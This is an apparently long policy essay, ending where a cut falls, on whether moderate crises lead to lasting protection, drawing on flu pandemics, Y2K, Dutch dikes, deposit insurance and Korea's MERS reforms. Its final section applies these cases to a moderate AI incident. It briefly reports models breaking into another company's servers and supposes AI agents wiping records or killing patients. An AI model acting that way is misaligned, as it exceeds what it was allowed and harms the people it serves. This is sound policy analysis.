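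The backlash against flu vaccination after the 1976 swine flu outbreak did not hold down vaccination rates indefinitely. The share of Americans aged 65 and over who got a flu shot rose from about a third in 1989 to nearly two-thirds by 1997. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes the backlash as enduring, and the episode did become a standard example for critics of vaccines. The phrase "swine flu fiasco" dates from a newspaper article published four days after the vaccination program was suspended.

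### The 2009 pandemic

In April 2009 another new swine flu virus appeared in Mexico and California. WHO declared a pandemic on June 11. Its pandemic phases were based on how far a virus had spread, not how many people it killed, so a mild virus could qualify as a pandemic. The declaration obliged several European governments to buy vaccine under contracts they had already signed.

Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. Most patients recovered without treatment. The vaccine was only just arriving by winter, when many Europeans had already lost interest in it. France had ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about 6 million people.

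The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments across the continent, held an inquiry into the handling of the H1N1 pandemic. Its resolution of June 24, 2010, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, criticised national governments and EU agencies as well as WHO. The resolution said there was "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had vastly overrated the seriousness of the pandemic, leading governments to waste money and frighten people needlessly. It also complained of secrecy in how decisions were made. Paul Flynn, the British MP who led the inquiry, called it "a pandemic that never really was" and the vaccination campaign "placebo medicine on a large scale", according to PharmaTimes' *Pharma slammed over "the pandemic that never was"*.

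WHO had meanwhile set up its own review by outside experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the best-known study of the 1976 programme. The committee agreed with some of the criticism. In its draft, it called WHO's definition of a pandemic and its phases "needlessly complex". It also objected that WHO had kept the names of its emergency advisers secret and had badly managed their possible conflicts of interest, since some had ties to drug companies (Medical Xpress (2011)). But it found "no evidence of malfeasance" (CTV News, *World not prepared for health emergency*). In its final report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), which WHO sent to its members in May 2011, the committee concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

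The two inquiries interpreted the pandemic's mildness differently. PACE concluded that the danger had been small, while Fineberg wrote that the world had been lucky.

The evidence favours Fineberg on the main point. When WHO declared the pandemic, its director-general said that nearly all patients had mild symptoms and that she expected the pandemic to be moderate, so the charge that WHO vastly overrated it is hard to defend. The count of confirmed deaths also left out most of the victims. Researchers led by Fatimah Dawood of CDC later estimated that the virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. That is similar to an ordinary flu season, but about 80 percent of the dead were under 65, whereas ordinary flu mostly kills older people. PACE's criticisms of secrecy, and of contracts that took effect however mild the virus was, were better founded.

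Much of the vaccine went to waste. In April 2010, rich countries were throwing away their surplus while poorer ones were still waiting for supplies, according to IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010). About 40 million American doses expired that summer. Discarding expired vaccine does not weaken preparedness, and governments that renegotiated their contracts to allow for a mild virus were correcting an error.

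France's masks are a more worrying case. Around the time of the 2009 pandemic, the state held about a billion surgical masks and a large stock of more protective respirators. When COVID arrived, it had about 117 million surgical masks and no respirators. Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister who had bought the supplies, had become known for extravagance, and her successors understandably did not want to repeat her experience. The stock also shrank because the government made employers responsible for their own workers' respirators in 2013, and because officials learned in 2018 that most of the ageing surgical masks were unfit for use and replaced only some of them. The United States ran short too, but for a reason unrelated to the 2009 pandemic's mildness. It had handed out about 85 million respirators that year and never replaced most of them.

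The record on plans is better. WHO's members endorsed the committee's 15 recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*. In the same month they adopted a framework that linked the sharing of flu viruses to access to vaccines, and in 2013 WHO replaced its phases with a simpler scheme that lets countries match their response to a virus's severity. The committee had also asked for a $100 million emergency fund, but WHO's members did not create one until 2015, after Ebola had killed thousands of people in West Africa. In the meantime, WHO's budget for outbreaks and crises had fallen by about half. The 2008 financial crash had left the agency short of money, so the mildness of the 2009 virus was at most one reason for the cut.

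### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read January 1, 2000 as January 1, 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more worldwide checking and repairing their systems. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people decided the problem had been a hoax or a racket for consultants.

Successful Y2K repairs would have produced a quiet New Year, so the quiet alone doesn't show whether they were needed. Countries that did less provide a better test. Italy and Russia started late, spent relatively little and had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. But they also relied less on old computers and could use software that others had already fixed. The errors that got through show that the fault was real. A British laboratory miscalculated the risk of Down's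 syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and the Pentagon temporarily could not process images from some of its spy satellites. The repairs were probably worth making in critical systems and excessive in many others, but few people who remember the episode as a joke have had reason to make that distinction.

### How much trust a false alarm costs

Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found little sign in South Carolina in 1996 of the "cry wolf" effect that officials often worry about, in which people ignore a warning because the last one was wrong. Many residents had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead, and less than two months later Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast. As Dillon recounts, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran. They could see that Bertha had been a real hurricane, which may have made the mistake easy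 to forgive.

Long runs of false alarms are more harmful. Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes, for which roughly three in four warnings are false. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 percent more people than would otherwise be expected. This effect is much smaller than if people had stopped listening to warnings altogether. Forecasters who issued fewer warnings to avoid it would also miss some tornadoes.

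A false alarm may do more damage to the people who raised it. Sencer lost his job, and Bachelot was mocked in France for ten years. WHO did not declare the West African Ebola outbreak an international emergency until August 2014, when more than 900 people had already died. Some observers thought the accusations over 2009 had made it timid. That is plausible, but emails obtained by the Associated Press show WHO officials worrying instead that a declaration would anger African governments and hurt their economies.

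## Crises that produced lasting protection

Some crises have produced protection that lasted decades after the alarm faded. The Netherlands still maintains the sea defences it planned after a flood in 1953, and American savers still rely on the deposit insurance that Congress created in 1933. Much smaller disasters can also have this effect. An outbreak that killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015 led to reforms that helped the country test for COVID within weeks of its first case.

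Protection may last because it has its own source of money, a permanent agency to run it, or a group of people who gain from it every year. Reversing it may be expensive once people have adapted to it. Its supporters may have had a proposal ready before the crisis, or the parties may have agreed on it. But some reforms that governments later reversed also had several of these advantages.

### Dutch sea defences after 1953

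On the night of January 31, 1953, a North Sea storm broke through dikes in the southwest of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Johan van Veen, an engineer at the national water agency, had warned for years that many dikes were too low and had already worked on plans to dam the estuaries. The government appointed a commission within three weeks. The Delta Act of 1958 committed the country to closing most of the estuaries and raising the other dikes. The last big barrier, near Rotterdam, opened in 1997.

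The commission also required defences for the most populated stretch of coast to withstand a sea level expected only once in 10,000 years. Mathematicians helped set this standard by comparing the cost of a higher dike with the damage it would prevent. The fixed standard gave later officials something to measure the dikes against once the memory of the flood had faded.

The national government paid for the large works from its general budget. Regional water boards, some of which date from the Middle Ages, maintain most of the dikes. The boards hold elections and collect their own taxes, so dike repairs do not have to compete with schools or pensions for money.

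The programme still met resistance. In the 1970s, fishermen and environmentalists objected to a dam across the Eastern Scheldt because it would have ruined the estuary's shellfish beds. The government switched to a more expensive barrier with gates that close only during storms. Work on the river dikes stalled because residents did not want to lose old houses and familiar landscapes. In early 1995 the rivers rose so high that the authorities evacuated about 250,000 people. The dikes held, but the near miss led parliament to pass a law within months to speed up the work.

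A 1996 law made regular inspections of Dutch flood defences compulsory. In 2011 inspectors found that about a third of the main defences fell short of the standard. Officials had a budget for closing the gaps, and the government now aims to bring all the main defences up to its current standards by 2050.

### American deposit insurance

A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. If customers fear that it will fail, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do, and the rush can destroy a sound bank. Deposit insurance removes that reason. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. In June 1933 Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which began covering up to $2,500 per depositor on January 1, 1934. Only nine insured banks failed that year, although many of the weakest had already closed.

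Members of Congress had already introduced 150 bills for some form of deposit guarantee since 1886, and eight states had tried their own schemes, which all collapsed. Large banks fought federal deposit insurance, and President Roosevelt had doubts about it. Small banks wanted it because it would make their deposits as safe as those of their bigger rivals. Banks pay for the insurance through premiums, and the FDIC repaid its start-up money to the government in the 1940s.

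Deposit insurance has lasted almost 93 years. Congress has raised the limit several times, and it has been $250,000 since 2008. Unlike most protection, deposit insurance benefits people in ordinary years, because savers can leave their money in a bank without checking the bank's finances. Repeal would put nearly every household's savings at risk at once.

Deposit insurance gives savers little reason to avoid reckless banks, and when the separate insurer for savings and loan associations failed in the 1980s, taxpayers lost about $124 billion. The FDIC's funding also weakened in good times. Its fund reached its target in the mid-1990s, and for the next ten years more than 90 percent of banks paid no premiums. By the end of 2009 the fund was $20.9 billion in deficit. Insured savers kept their money because the government backed the insurance and the FDIC could charge banks three years' premiums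 in advance.

### South Korea after MERS

Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, killed about one in five of the people known to have caught it in the South Korean outbreak. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, describes how it spread. In May 2015 a businessman who had returned from Bahrain visited three hospitals before anyone suspected MERS, and he infected 28 people. Five patients, including him, infected 153 of the 186 people who caught it. The public did not know which hospitals were safe. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people, and the country lost $2.6 billion in tourism revenue, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*.

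The National Assembly set up a special committee in July, which held nine hearings and questioned hospital directors about how the infection had spread. It then asked the state auditor to investigate the government's response. The reforms that followed dealt with the failures the hearings had examined:

- The disease control agency gained more authority, a round-the-clock emergency centre and full-time epidemiologists.
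- A new law required officials to publish where infected people had been, including which hospitals they had visited.
- Hospitals could claim compensation for losses from treating infectious patients, and people in quarantine could get paid leave and living expenses.
- Regulators could allow the use of a new test kit in an emergency before it had gone through the normal approval process.

The last of these was modelled on a similar power that the United States created in 2004, after the anthrax attacks. At a meeting in July 2015, Korean medical experts urged their government to copy it. Korean regulators first used the new power in August 2016, for MERS and Zika tests.

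In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland argued that a new law is evidence of learning only if people examined what went wrong and the law addresses it. By that test, the Korean reforms are much better evidence of learning than the hurried USA Patriot Act. Kim, who applies Birkland's model, adds that a crisis can bring together experts who keep defending the policy afterwards, as epidemiologists did in Korea and homeland security specialists did in the United States.

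South Korea also sustained its funding. Lee (2020), in *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*, reports that the country's infectious disease budget rose from $58 million to $135 million in 2016 and was still growing in 2020. About half of the 2016 budget went to research and development, including work on test kits, which gave biotech companies a reason to support the policy in years without an outbreak. The increase cost only about $1.50 a year per South Korean, or 3 percent of the tourism revenue lost in 2015.

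Another MERS case reached South Korea in September 2018. This time doctors diagnosed it in a day, according to WHO's *MERS shows vulnerability is universal*, and nobody else caught it. One contained case could be luck, but COVID was a much harder test of the country's preparedness.

### What the reforms did in 2020

In January 2020, officials invited about 20 biotech companies to a meeting, shared what they knew about the new virus and promised fast approval for a working test. One company had a prototype within a week. More than 100 laboratories helped check the accuracy of the kits. Regulators approved the first kit on February 4 and had approved four by the end of the month. The country was soon running 15,000 to 20,000 tests a day.

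By February 25, South Korea had tested more than 35,000 people and the United States 425, according to figures Kim quotes from a congressional hearing. Adjusted for population, South Korea had tested about 500 times as many. Both countries had the legal power to authorise tests quickly, and both first used it for COVID on the same day. Kim argues that the American power worked less well because officials had designed it mainly for distributing drugs and vaccines after a biological attack.

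The comparison with the United States exaggerates what the MERS reforms achieved. South Korea had a large known outbreak in Daegu by late February, so it had more people to test. In the United States, the CDC's first kits had a manufacturing fault, and until February 29 regulators required other laboratories to get authorisation before using their own tests. South Korea might have outpaced the United States in testing even without the reforms. But it could not have approved private companies' kits so quickly under its 2015 rules, and the companies had spent several years preparing with government money.

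The effect on deaths is harder to measure. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* (Shin and Ki, 2026) reports 30,605 Korean COVID deaths from 2020 to 2023. Per person, that is less than a fifth of the American toll. High vaccination rates must explain part of the difference, as must the habit of wearing masks, which many Koreans already had because of air pollution.

The reforms survived COVID as well. The disease control agency became independent in 2020, and the number of epidemiologists that the law provides for at national level rose from 30 to 100. Shin and Ki credit cooperation between the ruling and opposition parties. They relied on three experts who had worked on the laws to classify them, which may have made their account more favourable. However, the presidency changed parties in 2017, 2022 and 2025 without a general repeal. Some measures needed correcting,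 such as publishing patients' movements, which invaded their privacy. Later amendments limited what officials could disclose and required them to delete it afterwards.

The Korean system was also built for the previous outbreak. Its emergency power covered medical devices such as test kits, but not new vaccines or drugs. Kim describes South Korea as slow to authorise COVID vaccines and the United States as quick, which is consistent with each country's earlier crisis.

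### Why a moderate outbreak was enough

MERS killed far fewer Koreans than an ordinary flu season does, but it frightened people. In the terms of the hurricane experiments, it drew attention to the country's vulnerability rather than looking like a clean escape. It also exposed a specific failure that officials knew how to fix. The 2009 flu pandemic killed many more people worldwide, but Europeans ended up with unused vaccine and argued about whether the danger had been real.

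Evidence suggests that Korea was not unique. The SARS coronavirus killed 774 people in 2003. *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2020) compared Google searches across 178 countries and territories outside mainland China in late January 2020, when most had no COVID cases. People in places that had recorded SARS cases searched for "SARS" about twice as much as people elsewhere, and those in places with SARS deaths about five times as much. Governments in countries with SARS deaths also responded more strongly as COVID cases rose. For example, the link between case numbers and school closures was about twice as strong in those countries.

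Seventeen years is a long time for an outbreak to affect behaviour, since a flood's effect on insurance sales disappears within about nine. Many of the affected places are close to China, which could explain much of their concern, but the pattern held among non-Asian countries and after adjusting for trade with China. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* also found that countries with SARS experience did better against COVID. But experience did not guarantee a good response. France had a SARS death in 2003 and was short of masks in 2020. South Korea set up a crisis division in its disease agency in 2007, after SARS, yet failed to contain MERS quickly.

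### The Oil Pollution Act

In 1989 the Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into an Alaskan sound, though the spill killed no one directly. The next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, with no votes against the final version. The act made companies responsible for more of the cost of spills and required them to plan their response. It required new tankers to have double hulls, with a second layer of steel to contain the oil if the outer one breaks, and phased out older single-hulled ships by 2015.

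Congress had argued about oil spill liability for years, so much of the law was ready. In 1986, Congress had created a trust fund for spills, but the oil tax meant to finance it only started in January 1990. The act also required the oil industry to pay for citizens' councils in Alaska, through which fishing towns and Native villages monitor the tankers and terminals. These councils resemble the permanent, industry-funded watchdog that Coffee wants for finance.

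The double-hull rule has been the most secure part of the act. International rules soon required double hulls too, and once shipowners had replaced their fleets, repeal would have saved them little and helped competitors with cheaper ships. Large tanker spills fell from about eight a year worldwide in the 1990s to fewer than two in the 2010s. But they had already fallen from about 25 a year in the 1970s, so the act can explain only part of the decline.

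The tax has been much less secure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), it lapsed at the end of 1994 and did not return until 2006, by which time the fund had shrunk to $485 million. It lapsed again for all of 2019. The IRS confirmed that the tax expired again on December 31, 2025.

PEER's *Trump and Congress Just Gifted Big Oil a Multimillion Dollar Stocking Stuffer*, a commentary from an environmental group, says this leaves the country exposed to another major disaster. The immediate danger is small. The fund held $9.6 billion in September 2024 and was earning more in interest than it had recently been spending. It can pay out at most $1.5 billion for any one spill, so a larger balance would not help with a single catastrophe. Deepwater Horizon cost BP and other companies about $67 billion in 2010 and the years after. If a smaller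 company had caused it and gone bankrupt, the fund would have covered very little of that. Deepwater Horizon was also a well blowout, which double hulls on tankers could not have prevented.

### Which reforms survive

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studies what happens to American reforms after they pass, whether or not a crisis prompted them. He argues that the lasting ones break up the old network of agencies and interest groups and create new political incentives. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it also closed the agency that had protected them from competition, so no agency was left to restore the old rules. The 1986 tax reform removed many loopholes but left the lobbyists and the procedures for writing tax bills in place, and the loopholes came back.

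New supporters alone may not be enough to make a reform last. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, recounts Patashnik's view that changes to government purchasing won over many officials and technology companies, but the old interest groups remained. Members of Congress also still had more to gain from exposing scandals than from encouraging officials to take risks.

Patashnik and Zelizer add in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that a reform is in danger when its benefits arrive late. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, and charged richer pensioners up to $800 more a year. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Congress had passed the law by a huge margin but repealed it about a year later. Biggert-Waters failed in much the same way, because homeowners faced higher premiums before anyone could see a benefit.

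Patashnik and Zelizer also warned in 2013 that Dodd-Frank's origins in a crisis would count against it. If markets boomed, opponents could describe its rules as a response to a crash long past. Congress loosened the rules in 2018.

The table compares the four cases where protection lasted with four where governments at least partly reversed it. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

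| Case | Own source of money | Permanent agency | Group that gains every year | Costly to reverse | Ready proposal | Cross-party support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch sea defences | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Deposit insurance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted and grew |
| Korean MERS reforms | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Lasted and grew |
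| Oil Pollution Act | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted, but the tax lapsed |
| BRIC grants | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Cancelled, then restored by a court |
| Biggert-Waters | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Largely reversed within two years |
| COVID grants to health departments | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly expired or cancelled |
| Dodd-Frank's bank rules | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Loosened from 2018 |

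Every case had a permanent agency, so that cannot explain the difference. Dedicated funding doesn't separate the two groups either. It may still help, but legislators can suspend a tax or premium when the fund looks full, as they did with deposit insurance and oil spills. As Kingdon argues in his work on policy windows, a ready proposal helps a law pass, but Biggert-Waters had one too.

Cross-party support seems helpful but not enough. All four lasting reforms had it, but so did Biggert-Waters and the law behind BRIC. Support at the time of the vote may matter less than whether the parties still agree when the costs arrive.

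The best explanation for why some protections lasted is that they were hard to reverse. A government that abandoned its dikes or deposit insurance would cause immediate alarm, and tanker owners cannot get back what they spent on double hulls. By contrast, an agency can cancel a grant with a letter, and a bank can reduce its capital by buying back shares. Protections also seem to last better when some group regularly benefits from them. The Korean reforms would have been fairly easy to undo, but hospitals and test makers had reasons to keep them, and the reforms cost the public very little.

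These comparisons can't prove what made the reforms last, because the cases were chosen for how they turned out. A fair test would start with every reform that followed a crisis and record its features before anyone knew whether it would last. With only eight cases, a feature can also match the results by chance. If a separate coin toss decided whether each of the six features was present in each case, there would be about a 19 percent chance that at least one feature would match the outcome in seven or more cases. Reforms that lasted may also seem costly to reverse simply because nobody has reversed them.

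Broader data suggest that spending programmes are rarely abolished outright. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research by Berry, Burden and Howell, who found that a federal spending programme has about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, around 90 percent would survive the decade. But surviving programmes can shrink. The main American grant for public health preparedness still exists, but it has lost more than half its value since 2003.

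## What past crises predict about a moderate AI incident

In a moderate AI incident, an AI system causes real and public harm but kills few people or none, and society keeps working normally. An AI agent wiping a hospital chain's appointment records would qualify, but a pandemic that someone started with an AI's help would be far too large.

Public registers of AI incidents use broader definitions. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. AIAAIC, another register, covers sudden events that become public. Most events in either register are probably too small to interest a legislature.

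A warning shot is a limited AI-caused harm that people expect, or hope, will prompt action against larger ones. An incident is moderate if it does moderate damage, but whether it works as a warning depends on what people conclude from it. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) used the label a day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's servers, before anyone could know what would follow.

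### Eight predictions

Attention to a moderate AI incident would probably peak within weeks and then decline, because newer stories displace it and people lose interest as they learn what a remedy would cost. The earlier cases are better evidence for the decline than for its timing. Flood insurance sales peaked a year after the flood, but households renew policies once a year while news editors choose stories every day, so news coverage could peak much sooner.

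Legislators would introduce many bills and pass few. Introducing a bill is an easy way to show concern, but passing one takes a majority, and opponents can delay until the alarm fades. After COVID, only about one in eight state bills on emergency health powers became law.

Gun laws offer a better test, because researchers can compare states that had a mass shooting with states that did not. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, found that a shooting increased the number of firearm bills in the state by 15 percent over the following year but had no significant effect on the number of laws tightening gun restrictions. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening restrictions doubled. Many of those legislators believe that armed citizens deter attackers, so they saw looser laws as a way to protect people. An AI incident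 could similarly help whichever side already holds power, including people who think the right response is to use more AI.

Any laws that did pass after a moderate AI incident would mostly consist of older proposals, because attention fades before anyone can write a complicated law from scratch. Much of the USA Patriot Act and the Oil Pollution Act existed as proposals before the events that led Congress to pass them.

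Rules requiring companies to report and respond to incidents would pass more easily than rules requiring costly prevention. Reporting costs a company little, whereas it has a strong reason to fight a rule that delays a product. After a Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 and spread fallout across Europe, countries adopted two binding treaties within five months. One requires countries to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and the other concerns emergency assistance. Neither required safer reactors. The rule requiring oil tankers to have double hulls is an exception, because it mandated costly prevention.

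Companies would then try to weaken the new rules while agencies worked out the details, as banks did with Dodd-Frank. Voters would divide by party once one party became identified with the remedy and the other party's leaders attacked it. Republicans and Democrats trusted the CDC about equally in April 2020, before their views diverged, so early agreement about AI might not last either. Denmark's experience suggests that party leaders can prevent such a split.

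If an incident did little damage, many people would take it as proof that AI is safe. In the hurricane experiments, people reacted similarly when a near miss looked like a clean escape. A company that stressed how quickly it had contained its system would encourage this conclusion.

Protection would fall below its earlier level mainly if the response visibly burdened people. Flood insurance sales returned roughly to normal after each surge, and bank capital is still above its level before the crash. But many states left officials with weaker emergency health powers than before, after officials had used those powers to close businesses and schools. An AI incident followed only by hearings and new paperwork would give voters little to resent, but a long shutdown of AI services that people rely on might provoke a backlash. The loosening of gun laws is a partial exception, because it did not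 depend on a burdensome response to the shooting.

The table gives a sign that would count against each prediction. The exact thresholds are judgements.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Attention peaks within weeks | After three months without a new incident, news coverage is still above half its peak |
| Many bills, few laws | Bills introduced after the incident pass more often than earlier AI bills did |
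| New laws use old proposals | The main parts of the first major law appear in no earlier bill or published plan |
| Reporting and response duties beat costly prevention | The first major law limits what companies may build or release |
| Companies weaken rules in implementation | Agencies finish the rules on time and about as strict as first proposed |
| Views divide by party once one party owns the remedy | A year after one party adopts a remedy, the gap between the parties' voters has not grown |
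| People read slight harm as proof of safety | Support for precautions rises after a nearly harmless incident and stays higher |
| Protection falls below its old level mainly after costly responses | Governments repeal older AI rules although the response cost the public little |

Rulemaking and repeal take years, so nobody can test the predictions about them soon after an incident.

### What a warning shot would need

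The argument that a moderate AI incident would lead governments to prepare for worse ones is similar to Kingdon's account of policy windows. Catastrophic AI risk is abstract, and governments rarely spend much to prevent something that has never happened. After an incident, lawmakers would have more direct evidence of the risk.

In 2026, researchers who want governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) listed eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet. They applied the first seven to several possible events, and the table summarises their reasoning about two of those events.

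| Condition | Meaning | Pandemic started with AI's help | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Plausible, since safeguards are imperfect | Plausible, though AI also helps defenders |
| Timely | It leaves time to prevent something worse | Doubtful, because the pandemic could absorb governments' attention | Plausible |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if essential services stop |
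| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Yes | Doubtful, since attacks may worsen gradually |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people thought plausible | Yes | Doubtful, after years of warnings |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Doubtful, as even COVID's origin is disputed | Fairly likely |
| Provokes hostility to AI | People want less AI development | Doubtful, since AI would help find treatments | Doubtful, since AI would help with defence |
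| Response available | A worked-out policy has advocates ready | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The researchers call hostility to AI development "backlash". This is almost the reverse of the backlash after COVID, which was directed at protective measures.

The assessments leave out whether a response is available because that depends more on campaigners than on the event. The earlier cases suggest that having one available matters a great deal, at least for getting a law passed.

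Two cyberattacks show that an event can be visceral without being technically impressive. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers in the Southeast queued for petrol.

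These conditions are demanding because the researchers want a halt to superintelligence. A law requiring companies to report incidents could pass without the public turning against AI, just as Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act without Americans giving up oil.

The researchers cite COVID as evidence that even enormous harm may not lead to prevention. They put the toll at 15 to 35 million extra deaths and argue that societies have since done surprisingly little about measures such as stockpiling masks and disinfecting indoor air. The decline in pandemic funding supports their argument, although some gains lasted. But a disaster's size is a poor guide to the response, since the much smaller MERS outbreak led to lasting reform in South Korea.

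### Who learns from a disaster

Some opponents of superintelligence think people would probably draw the wrong lesson from a warning shot. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a disaster people survive would almost certainly involve a much weaker AI than the kind that could kill everyone. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping with a weapon, the AI's developer could say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick. The public might then accept faster development as the remedy.

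The same supplement also cites COVID, after which risky virus research became more politicised but was not banned worldwide. It notes, however, that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such work. Its other example is the September 11, 2001 attacks, after which the United States invaded Iraq, as some American officials had already wanted to do. A shock can therefore lead to drastic action, but that action may have more to do with existing plans than with the cause of the shock.

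Some campaigners argue that people learn from disasters only if they are already prepared to interpret them. Suppose an AI managing intensive-care equipment killed thousands of patients across many hospitals. One hospital might first blame a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. The campaigners conclude that they should explain the risks now instead of hoping for a disaster.

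This argument fits the dispute over Three Mile Island, in which the nuclear industry presented the accident as proof that its safety systems worked. It would also help explain why having proposals ready matters, since the people who wrote them can immediately tell officials what an event means. But the argument is hard to test, because its supporters can say the public was not prepared enough whenever a disaster fails to bring reform.

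Others reply that politicians don't need a disaster to make them act, because advanced AI threatens their own lives. Most politicians could safely wait for an oil spill before regulating tankers, but a single AI catastrophe might kill them along with everyone else. If politicians understood this, they would treat AI as they treat a possible war. People who make this argument cite nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

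That example is only partly encouraging. Governments grasped the danger early, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want disarmament. But they could not agree on the details, and both built thousands of nuclear weapons. Recognising that a technology is dangerous can make a government more eager to get it first.

The essay *Warning shots* makes a similar point about Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Americans already knew about Soviet weapons, but the satellite made the danger feel real. Congress put far more money into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Sputnik was a very effective warning, and it also led to a race with the Soviet Union.

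### The fear of another Three Mile Island

Many supporters of AI worry instead that a moderate incident would cause an overreaction, and they often point to nuclear power. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS that also appeared in Just Security, cites an analysis linking Three Mile Island to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. The comparison is also common in opinion pieces, such as the Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition*.

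The evidence that Three Mile Island did so much damage to the American nuclear industry is weak. Hultman and Koomey's *Three Mile Island* (2013) reports that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Their earlier analysis, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, notes that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand had dropped from about 7 percent a year to about 3 percent. Utilities already had far more spare capacity than they needed, and interest rates reached about 20 percent just as utilities were borrowing to build. New safety rules after the accident did raise costs and delay some plants, but Koomey and Hultman think the other causes together mattered more.

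International studies disagree about whether the 1979 Three Mile Island accident affected reactor construction worldwide. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013), which covers 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, found that the accident had no worldwide effect on construction starts. It found that Chernobyl did, although the effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. The paper also cites a study by Fuhrmann that found strong effects from both accidents. Researchers who compare the years before and after 1979 can easily attribute the effects of other changes at the time, such as high interest rates, to the accident.

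Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, also date the break in nuclear growth to Chernobyl. They estimate that the accident led to 389 fewer nuclear plants worldwide, and that air pollution from the fossil fuels burned instead caused the loss of 318 million years of life, though they warn against taking the second figure literally. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) concludes from their data that Chernobyl ended nuclear construction in the United States. That is doubtful, because American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978. Plants take years to build, so the number in operation could keep growing through the mid-1980s and then level off as the last orders were finished.

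Estimates of the harm from Three Mile Island have a similar problem. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the accident halted the growth of American nuclear power and that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. That figure depends on how many reactors utilities would have built without the accident. The cancellations before 1979 suggest that they would have built far fewer than they had planned.

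Overreaction is still a danger after a larger disaster. Makarin and colleagues found that fewer new plants opened after Chernobyl, so democracies kept older ones running past their planned retirement, and older plants were more likely to have accidents. A ban on new AI models could similarly keep people using old ones. That would reduce safety only if the new models were safer, which is less certain than it was for nuclear plants because new models are also more capable.

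Nuclear power also had a powerful competitor in fossil fuels. After Chernobyl, donations from fossil fuel companies to members of Congress rose and became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became more likely to speak against it. AI has no rival industry of comparable size, so an incident of the same severity would probably damage it less.

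Three Mile Island also led to lasting protection. In December 1979 the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and lets companies compare their safety records. It became the model for an international body created after Chernobyl.

CNAS argues that the risk of overreaction is a reason for some preparation, not a reason to oppose all regulation. It wants the government to keep its AI experts, test advanced models and collect incident reports so that officials don't have to improvise broad restrictions during a crisis.

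### Incidents that recur within months

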